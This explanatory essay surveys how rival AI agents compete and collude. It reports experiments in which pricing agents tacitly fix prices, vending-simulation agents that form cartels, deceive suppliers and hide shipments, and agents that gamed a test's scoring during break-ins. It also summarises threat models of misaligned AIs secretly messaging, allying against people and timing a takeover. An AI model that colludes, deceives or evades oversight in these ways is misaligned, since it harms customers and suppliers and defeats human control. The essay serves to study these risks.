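|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $222 | $222 |
| Both charge $1.93 | $337 | $337 |
| The first charges $1.66, the second $1.93 | $413 | $198 |

When both shops charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. When both charge $1.93, either can earn an extra $76 in a day by cutting its price to $1.66. But if the other shop responds by dropping to $1.47 and the first has to follow, each earns $115 a day less than it did at $1.93, so a single day of this price war costs the first shop more than it gained from the cut. The threat of a price war can therefore sustain tacit collusion, in which both shops stay at $1.93 even if their owners have never spoken.

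The threat of a price war deters only a shop that cares enough about future profit. If the war would last forever, undercutting is profitable only for a shop that values a dollar tomorrow at less than 40 cents today. With four shops in the same market, the threshold rises to about 56 cents, because a shop that undercuts takes customers from three others.

The other shop also has to notice the price cut. If the cut stayed secret for a week, it would bring in $532, and the price war would have to last at least five days to make it unprofitable. Being able to see each other's actions, which helps developers slow down together in Fudenberg and Koh's models, can therefore also help sellers overcharge together.

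### From simple programs to language models

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors had two programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices and gradually favours the most profitable ones. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they still set prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other charged low prices for several rounds, and then both returned to the high price.

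Researchers disagree about whether such results show real coordination or only programs that stopped experimenting too early. Few firms had reason to use Q-learning, because it needs long training and competitors can easily exploit it.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Lee reports a 2024 study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had only found better prices for its owner, one station's adoption should have been enough to raise margins. The study covers older software, so it does not show what language models would do.

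Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with two copies of GPT-4. Each agent received the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next decision. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The researchers did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer.

The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and a small change in the wording of their instructions made a large difference. When the instructions stressed profit, the agents' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The main results also held with the more recent GPT-5.2.

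The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Substituting a plan to undercut the competitor lowered the price by about as much. The notes therefore influenced prices, but there may be other influences that they don't reveal.

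Sellers can also collude by dividing customers or products between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of each of two products to make. They tended to specialise in different products, again without communicating.

How a firm sets up its agent affects how the agent competes, as does the choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller, which should push prices almost down to cost. Agents that saw every past price and set a new one each round kept prices high against copies of themselves, but agents that received a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for 25 rounds at a time moved towards the competitive level.

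### Number and variety of agents

More sellers usually make tacit collusion harder. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They made some agents patient by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and made others short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
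| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The rise with three agents is surprising, though a market with more sellers can have more room for prices to increase. In the drinks market, the price that maximizes the shops' combined profit is 31% above the competitive price with two shops and 54% above it with four. Collusion had nearly disappeared with five agents.

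Lee found that four sellers can collude much more successfully if they use models other than the ones in that experiment. He took the cheapest current model from each of four developers and gave each model little or no time to reason. He ran markets of four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. The competitive price was $1.33, and the price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was $2.05. In the table, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit of a perfect cartel.

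| Four sellers | Share of the possible cartel gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| All GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

The first four rows don't show the most collusion, which they should if copies of a model understood each other especially well. Collusion averaged 40% in markets with one model and 31% across all the mixed markets, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A separate study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee describes, compared pairs of sellers and also found roughly as much collusion between different models as between copies.

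The market with one of each model came closest to competition, with half its runs ending near the competitive price. It was also the only mixed market significantly less collusive than the average of its same-model counterparts, although whether that result holds after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures depends on the statistical test. Using a variety of models may therefore reduce collusion, but having two suppliers instead of one can't be relied on to do so.

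The high prices in Lee's markets did not depend much on price wars. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. They lowered their prices over the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped changing them. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. DeepSeek agents charged six cents less than Gemini agents in the same market and earned considerably more, but customers still paid far more than the competitive price.

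The GPT agents' prices often drifted so high that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both customers and sellers. Their negative score therefore does not mean that they competed hard. An authority that looked only at the sellers' profits would have missed the overpricing.

### Agents running rival businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has them run a simulated business in Vending-Bench, which involves much more than setting prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

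In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can also email one another, so they can collude openly. The results from 2026 vary a great deal between models:

- In February, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, according to Futurism.
- In May, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to raise prices together with a competitor because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules", according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for refusing.
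- Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing in the Arena, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.
- In a test published by August, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 coordinated prices and then broke their deals. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).
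- In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in any of four games, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports.

These results show no steady trend. Even within one developer's range, models that refused to collude were released both before and after models that colluded readily. Four games are also too few to establish that a model never colludes.

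The September models finished with less money when they competed in the Arena than when each ran a machine alone. The average drop was 27% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for Grok 4.7 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Part of this drop would have occurred even without lower prices, because the models shared a location.

The three September models competed on price, but all of them deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A supplier to such businesses would gain little from the lack of collusion between them.

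Andon Labs ran the models both alone and against each other, and the instruction to do whatever it takes probably encourages the dishonesty in both cases, so rivalry may not be the cause. Opus 4.8's refusal is weak evidence of good intentions because the model seemed to expect a penalty. An agent that behaves well to avoid a penalty may collude if it thinks nobody will find out.

Andon Labs also runs real vending machines, where AI agents decide what to stock and how much to charge. It had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The machines are in different offices, so they do not test how agents behave next to a rival.

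### Competing for an audience

Agents also compete through what they tell people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
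| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is relative to the starting level, so it may sound more alarming than it is. If 2% of posts had contained disinformation at first, the share would have risen to about 5.8%. It matters more that the models became less truthful despite being instructed to stick to the facts.

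If exaggerated claims win more customers and a developer trains its agent on what wins, the agent will exaggerate more, even if nobody tells it to lie. This could also happen when an AI developer's agents describe how safe its products are, which weakens the case for relying on customers to reward the safer firm.

### What the simulations leave out

A real business that cheats its suppliers soon has trouble finding new ones, and one that lies to customers may face refund demands, bad reviews and lawsuits. Reputation should therefore discourage much of the deception. The effect of reputation on price-fixing is less clear, because sellers who have known each other for years can trust each other to keep prices high.

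Human managers would probably correct agents' mistakes that lose the firm money, but not those that cost only its customers. In 4 of the 20 Gemini markets in Lee's experiment, every seller stayed at $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. A manager would notice the missing sales. But a manager whose agent had reached a price near $2.05 would see excellent profits and have little reason to intervene.

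The pricing experiments also keep the number of sellers and the customers' preferences fixed. In real markets, high prices normally attract new competitors, and changes in demand make it harder to tell whether a rival has cut its price or customers have gone elsewhere. Both should make collusion harder than it is in the laboratory. But most of these experiments prevent agents from communicating, while real agents often can. Knudsen (2026) reports in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that an Anthropic test of how well agents work together led to price-fixing and sabotage.

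Price competition is also only one way AI firms can check each other. Two agents might keep prices high while their owners still look for faults in each other's systems. Higher profits could even make the owners more cautious, if AI firms behave like the banks that took fewer risks when they had more future income to lose. The experiments did not measure either effect.

### How the law treats pricing software

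Competition law generally forbids agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. It applies easily when people make the agreement and software carries it out. In 2016, for example, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pursued two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon who had agreed not to undercut each other, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) recounts.

Competitors can also coordinate through a shared supplier. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over information sharing between competitors. RealPage settled and accepted limits on its future conduct, according to the law firm Bristows. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that in March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a pricing tool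 from CoStar.

AI products can give pricing advice even if no one designed them as pricing tools. Bristows describes a formal warning by the Danish competition authority about an AI accounting assistant that compared its users' fees. In the authority's example, the assistant suggests that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charge less than the local average.

High prices are much harder to prosecute when agents reach them independently, because there may be no agreement for a court to find. Agents that email each other about a minimum price, as in Vending-Bench Arena, leave a record much like that of a human cartel, while those that only watch each other's prices leave almost no record. Lee's results also complicate the question of whom to hold responsible, because the seller whose agent kept the price high often earned less than the seller whose agent followed at a slightly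 lower price.

Authorities are warning firms not to blame the software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in a 2026 speech, which Fish and colleagues quote, that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now screens markets for signs of algorithmic collusion, according to Conventus Law. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026).

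The CMA has also told firms that they are accountable for what their AI agents do, even if another company supplied the agents, as Pinsent Masons explains. But that guidance concerns consumer law, such as the rules against misleading customers, and does not settle whether two agents that match each other's prices without communicating have made an agreement.

A firm that wants to obey the law cannot rely on its agent's answer about whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no, although agents using GPT-4 had done something very similar in their experiment. Instructions not to collude may not be enough either. They made a difference when Keppo and colleagues gave them to GPT-5-mini, but in the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues only outside enforcement reduced collusion. Bichler and colleagues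 add that an auditor who examines the model and its instructions could still miss the cause of high prices, because the same model may compete or keep prices high depending on the data it receives and how often it sets a price.

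## Whether rival AI systems would side with each other against people

Agents that fix prices cheat customers but leave people in charge of the firms. It would be far worse if AI systems from rival firms worked together to end human control, as the two computers do in *Colossus*. Only misaligned systems could do this, because an agent that does what its owner wants would not join a competitor's agent against that owner. The debate is mostly about future systems much more capable than people, so it depends more on reasoning and analogy than on experiments.

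### Rewards for exposing a rival

David Brin, the science-fiction writer, thinks rivalry is the only thing that could control such systems. In his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul*, he argues that societies have only ever restrained powerful people by making them compete under rules, in markets, democracy, courts, science and sport. A lawyer looks for flaws in the other side's case because she wants to win, and the judge does not have to be cleverer than both lawyers. Brin expects that soon only an AI will be quick enough to catch another AI cheating, so he wants AIs to watch each other in the same way.

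In the essay and in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin proposes three measures:

- Each powerful AI would have its own identity, tied to a core program on one particular computer. Anyone could contact that computer to check who they were dealing with, and customers and other AIs would refuse to deal with an AI that had no such core.
- An AI that exposed a rival's misdeeds would receive more memory, processing power or other resources.
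- An AI that grew and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none became too big for the others to compete with.

Today's competition between AI firms does not meet the first condition. Brin says AIs cannot be true rivals while a corporation controls them, so his argument does not imply that competition between OpenAI and Google is enough.

Courts and markets also have judges and regulators who can punish either side, and who try to stop competitors from making secret deals. Brin accepts that competition needs referees, but he does not say who would judge the AIs or how. He also expects some of the AIs to cheat. He hopes they will choose to keep the system going because it serves them too. In *Contemplating artificial intelligence* (2026), he suggests that they will see no sign of alien civilisations and conclude that concentrated power leads to stagnation. That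 is a lot to expect from AIs whose aims nobody knows, and Brin writes of the whole proposal, "I don't know that it will work."

### Conditions in which collusion fails

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would rather design the setting in which AIs work than rely on them to see its benefits. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in his newsletter AI Prospects, he describes splitting a large task among many systems. Some compete to propose plans, and others look for flaws in those plans. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out, and other systems check budgets and compliance with the rules.

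A misleading proposal succeeds in this arrangement only if every critic lets it pass. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that all of them fail to expose it is 34% with three critics and 3% with ten. If the ten are copies of one model and always respond the same way, the chance is 70%, the same as with one critic. Drexler therefore wants critics that differ in their training, knowledge and aims.

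He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that make it harder. The table's last column compares them with the agents rival firms now use.

| Easier to collude | Harder to collude | Agents of rival firms |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | A few leading developers, each running many copies |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it | Depends on whether defence is as strong as attack |
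| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and aims | Similar training, different owners |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Many can reach each other online |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that are hard to see | Many work for long periods and keep notes |
| All of them know about these conditions | They lack this knowledge | Models learn from much of the same public text |

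Rival firms' agents do not fit the middle column well. Drexler's argument concerns question-answering systems that a designer can isolate, with fixed models that do not remember earlier questions. A developer could build such a system inside its own company, and a competitor's model could be useful there as a critic with a different history. Releasing agents onto the open internet to compete for customers removes most of the protections he lists.

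Drexler's claim is also modest. He needs to show only that people can build some useful arrangements in which AIs would fail to collude, not that AIs never collude. However, another developer might find a single, less constrained system more profitable, and Drexler's conditions would not prevent the developer from building one.

### Several ruling AIs instead of one

Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, starts from a gloomier position. AIs already run the world, and the question is whether people would be better off under several than under one. Wu concludes that several would be better in each of three cases:

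- **All the AIs are indifferent or hostile to people.** A single ruler could exterminate people whenever it liked. With several, one might block the extermination because it would help a competitor, and people might recover some strength while the AIs fought.
- **All of them want to help.** A well-meaning AI could still misunderstand what people want, for example by drugging everyone to make them happy. Other AIs could stop it and repair the damage.
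- **Some help people and others do not.** People could join the friendly AIs. Under a single ruler that only partly cared about them, they would have no one to turn to.

The second case is the most convincing because it requires only that the AIs make different mistakes. The first requires that they care more about harming one another than about whatever they would gain by getting rid of people.

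Wu also defines competition as a situation in which no AI can destroy or control another. This rules out a war that leaves one winner, one of the main ways having several AIs could turn out badly. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* mentions another problem, that AIs may not keep their original aims. The essay warns that if they go on learning from each other, even random changes in their views would mostly take them further from what people want.

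### A deal that leaves people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the book's online supplement, responds to proposals like Brin's by comparing people to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children can reward informers from a chest of treasure. The rewards work only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

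The size of the reward therefore matters less than whether people will still be able to pay it. Suppose 20 AIs could seize resources worth 100 and share them equally, getting 5 each. An AI offered a reward of 10 for warning people would do better to take a guaranteed share if it thinks the other 19 are more than 50% likely to win despite the warning, because the expected value of the reward would then be less than 5.

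Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a monitor clever enough to understand another AI's tricks may be clever enough to betray people itself, and that catching an AI in a lie does not tell anyone how to build an honest one. They expect AIs to be most tempted to collude when people are about to use the AIs' work to build a superintelligence that people can trust, because misaligned AIs would never get another chance to take over.

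*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes how the deal could work. Two AIs agree to leave each other's property alone. They have no reason to include people, who cannot do them much harm. Stealing from people would not make other AIs distrust the thief, just as a farmer's neighbours do not expect him to rob them because he takes eggs from his hens. The AIs could confirm each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or they could jointly build a third AI to act for both. People could not safely join in, because they could not tell an honest design from a dishonest one.

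Yudkowsky and Soares think that one AI may well dominate, and do not claim that there will be several comparable ones. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, they say that cooperating AIs would leave nothing for people unless one of them already cared about people.

That exception could matter because, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argued, several AIs are more likely than one to include a friendly one. This does not hold if all the AIs share a flaw. A friendly AI could use its share of the deal to protect people, as long as the others could not overpower it.

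### Allies who do not trust each other

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* addresses the hope that AIs misaligned with people will also be misaligned with each other, so that people can set them against one another. It gives three ways the AIs might cooperate anyway.

The first way rival AIs could conspire is by reasoning alike. Good reasoners should reach similar conclusions, so a superintelligent AI might predict what another would do by working out what it would do itself, much as two friends questioned separately by the police might invent the same alibi. If each AI could see that they would all do better by conspiring, they could all start without exchanging a message. They would have to be extremely similar, though, because two AIs that reason the same way can still act differently if they want different things or know different facts.

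Rival AI systems could hide messages in ordinary text or code. Yudkowsky and Soares say today's models can already send each other secret messages, even if developers trained them separately.

The essay's main argument, which depends on neither of these, is that powerful parties negotiate with each other faster and more often than with weak ones. By the time people have made one AI an offer, that AI may have exchanged thousands of messages with its rival. It can use the offer to get better terms from the rival and then turn people down.

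A reader of the essay objected that real software does not work like this. An AI might spend a fraction of a second checking a hospital patient's treatment, then lose all memory of it and check whether a building is stable. It would not know who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching, so it would have little chance to plot. This is close to Drexler's design, but the objection applies less well to agents that run for days and talk to other firms' agents.

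Another reader expected the AIs to split into two camps, like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Those that partly cared about people would share a common cause, and the rest would form a weaker alliance of convenience. But the Soviet Union and the democracies fought together because they shared an enemy, despite their different values. If AIs see human control as a shared enemy, those with very different values could ally for the same reason.

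### How rival empires treated the people between them

The essay illustrates its argument with a story about colonisation. Two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in a tribe's territory. A clever member of the tribe offers to guide one of them to valuable resources and lead the other into a trap. But the two nations' representatives meet each other much more often than they meet him. They soon work out what he is doing, and the nation he was plotting against makes his chosen partner a better offer. The two nations end up dividing the gains without the tribe.

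Rival empires sometimes cooperated against the people they colonized. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African government took part. Several of these powers fought each other in the First World War 30 years later, so their rivalry was real, but it had not protected Africans.

At other times, rivalry did help the weaker side. The reader who proposed the two camps also pointed out that colonial powers fought each other constantly. When the essay's author asked how often playing both sides had left a colonised people better off, the reader answered only that Native American nations fared very differently. The Cherokee, for example, did much better than the Pequot, and the reader thought their choices of ally were probably part of the reason.

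The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are probably the best example of a people who gained, for a time, from playing both sides. In 1701 they made treaties with both France and England, and for about half a century they received trade and gifts from both. Their support was valuable because they held the land between the two empires and could have hurt either by joining the other. But Britain took Canada from France in a war that ended in 1763. Britain no longer had to compete for their support, so it cut back its gifts, and settlers pushed further into Haudenosaunee land.

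This suggests that a weaker party can benefit from a rivalry while it lasts and both sides want its help. But it is not strong evidence about AI. Empires depended on local people for food, guides, soldiers and labour, and their messages home took months to arrive. AIs might need people much less, and could negotiate with each other almost instantly.

### How much trust an alliance needs

Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for resources worth 100, and a war between them would destroy 30. Each could expect to gain 35 from a war, half of the remaining 70. If people helped one AI, its chance of winning would rise to 60% and its expected gain to 42. But each AI would get 50 if they split the resources peacefully.

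If a betrayal would leave the first AI with nothing, it should accept people's help unless it is more than 84% sure that its rival will keep the deal. If the war would destroy only 10, it should accept however much it trusts its rival, because people's help would bring its expected gain to 54.

Rival AIs could therefore side with each other without having anything in common, as long as they had a damaging conflict to avoid and a way to ensure they kept their promises. People usually rely on courts for this, but AIs plotting against people could not.

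There is little evidence that current models can make binding deals. Some agents in vending-machine simulations agreed on prices and then undercut each other. Neither people nor AIs can yet read a model's weights well enough to verify its aims. In 2026, agents also cooperated without being told to and against the rules of their tests, but in the clearest case the agents came from a single developer and had no conflict of interest.

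Better tools for inspecting models could help both AIs and people. If an AI can prove to another AI that it is honest, it might be able to prove this to people too. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could follow the proof. But AIs' ability to make binding deals will probably improve gradually, and people may be able to detect clumsy early attempts at collusion while people still control the computers.

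Competition does not guarantee that rival AIs will stay different enough to distrust each other. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that they might share parts of their weights, as bacteria exchange genes, and so become more alike.

### What people could offer

*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. AIs and people could then make many small trades, which over time would be worth more to both than a conflict. A right not to suffer needless harm would do little for human safety, because it would give AIs nothing to trade.

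The proposal assumes that AIs will keep wanting something from people. They now depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, which gives people a good deal of bargaining power. The threat to switch AIs off is harder to use well, because it also gives every misaligned AI the same reason to get rid of human control.

People's bargaining position could become much weaker as AI improves. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict with people that would destroy 30 of the 100 units at stake. It can expect 42 from fighting, so a peaceful deal that gives each side 50 is better for both. A few years later, it has a 95% chance of winning, and the conflict would destroy only 5. It can now expect about 90 from fighting, so it no longer prefers the deal. Courts could hold it to the deal only if someone strong enough enforced their rulings.

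Yudkowsky and Soares compare the legal approach to a city whose laws put mice in charge and give them most of the property. They expect that the human residents would soon run the city, however well drafted the laws were. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) gives a less bleak example. Cats are weaker than people, yet they get people to feed them, stroke them and often pay for a vet. But people also work together to have cats neutered. People in a world of powerful AIs might similarly live comfortably without control over important decisions.

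Rival AIs could slow this loss of bargaining power if they competed for people's labour, land or political support. This would help people most while the AIs were closely matched, because a small contribution from people could then decide the outcome.

### Attacks that come too early

In the essay *AGI Battle Royale*, the pseudonymous writer titotal expects misaligned AIs to be too threatened by each other to wait for a good opportunity. An AI trying to turn the universe into paperclips and one trying to turn it into pencils cannot both succeed, so each new AI with a different goal threatens all the existing ones.

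In titotal's simple model, an AI's overall chance of success is its chance of defeating people divided by the number of AIs that will then fight over the world. Suppose the chance of defeating people starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half every year. The AI does best to wait about six and a half years, when its overall chance peaks at nearly 7%. If instead the number of AIs doubles every year and the chance of defeating people grows by half, the AI's overall chance falls the longer it waits, so it does best to attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail.

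Competition between developers could act as a check without anyone intending it. A misaligned AI's developer may soon replace it with a version that has slightly different goals, and frequent new releases would shorten the time it had to prepare an attack. titotal expects a series of failed attacks, sabotage between AIs and warnings from one AI about another, all of which would alert people before a more capable system attacked.

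Alliances would also be unstable. In one of titotal's examples, two AIs each have a 50% chance of eventually winning if both wait. If only one attacks, its chance rises to 51% and the other's falls to 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they fight. If one AI gets close to winning, the others may help people stop it.

The result depends heavily on the AIs being unable to make binding deals. If an attacker lost even two percentage points by breaking an agreement, both AIs could safely wait as long as each expected the other to wait too. One reader suggested that the paperclip-makers might compromise on, say, 70% red paperclips and 30% blue. An AI with more limited goals might also have no reason to fight over the universe.

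titotal's optimism also depends on takeover being difficult and on new AIs appearing quickly. If training a very capable AI remains so expensive that only a few firms can do it, each AI will face fewer threats and have more reason to wait. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 do not settle which is more likely, since METR found that the agents in the largest one were mainly trying to learn how a test scored them.

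titotal suggests that an AI could arrange for a rival AI to carry out an attack that killed hundreds or thousands of people before failing. Frightened governments might then restrict new AI systems but leave the first AI running because it seemed safe, which would give it more time to prepare.

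## What AI developers have done when a rival held back

Claims about how rival AI systems would treat each other still rest mostly on argument, but there is now a short record of how rival AI companies behave. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their work while competitors decided whether to do the same. Both companies already had safety policies that depend partly on what competitors do.

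### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, PC Gamer reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that requirement.

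Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

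Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
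- If every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will at least match their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could also afford, Anthropic will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

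The first commitment resembles the leader's strategy in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which is to take only as many precautions as its lead allows. This commitment would seldom apply now, because the median lead between top models is only seven weeks. The second does not apply if even one close competitor is careless. So neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a promise would matter most. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in November it postponed a training run even though these commitments probably did not require it to.

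OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous models, in April 2025. The company wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

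The promise to stay more protective is weak by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 80%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 85% and still be more protective than the rival, but 15 times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition about overall risk is stricter, though OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The promise to announce any change would at least let outsiders see when OpenAI had loosened its safeguards in response to a rival.

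### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Every model tested except o3, including Anthropic's own, had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

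OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made few false claims. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but did worse than o3 at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards.

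It is hard to show that the exercise changed either company's products. OpenAI said that GPT-5 did better on flattery, false claims and misuse, but it had released GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out, so it probably did most of that work without the results.

The tests show that competitors can find and publish each other's faults. Each company also learned of something the other's model did better, which is more useful than a score without a comparison. But both companies had agreed to take part, and either could refuse next time. The tests also covered only released models. About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in a year later were running an internal OpenAI research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an article by the American law firm Holland & Knight. No competitor could have tested that model beforehand.

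### The pauses of 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause model training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

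On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

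The table compares these pauses with competitors' releases. The dates come from company announcements, TecAdmin, news reports and two commentaries critical of Anthropic: Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Period | Who held back | What competitors released |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI, on some training | xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) |
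| August | Anthropic, on its riskier training environments | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September) |
| Late September | OpenAI, on its most capable models | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September) |
| November to January | Anthropic, on pretraining | Four Gemini 4 models from Google (mid-October to 18 November), a new OpenAI flagship (November) |

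The table shows no competitor delaying a product because another company had paused. It is also poor evidence that anyone took advantage of a pause, because companies set release dates well in advance. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 before news of OpenAI's September pause came out, and must have trained it even earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in August, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own agents, so neither was necessarily following the other.

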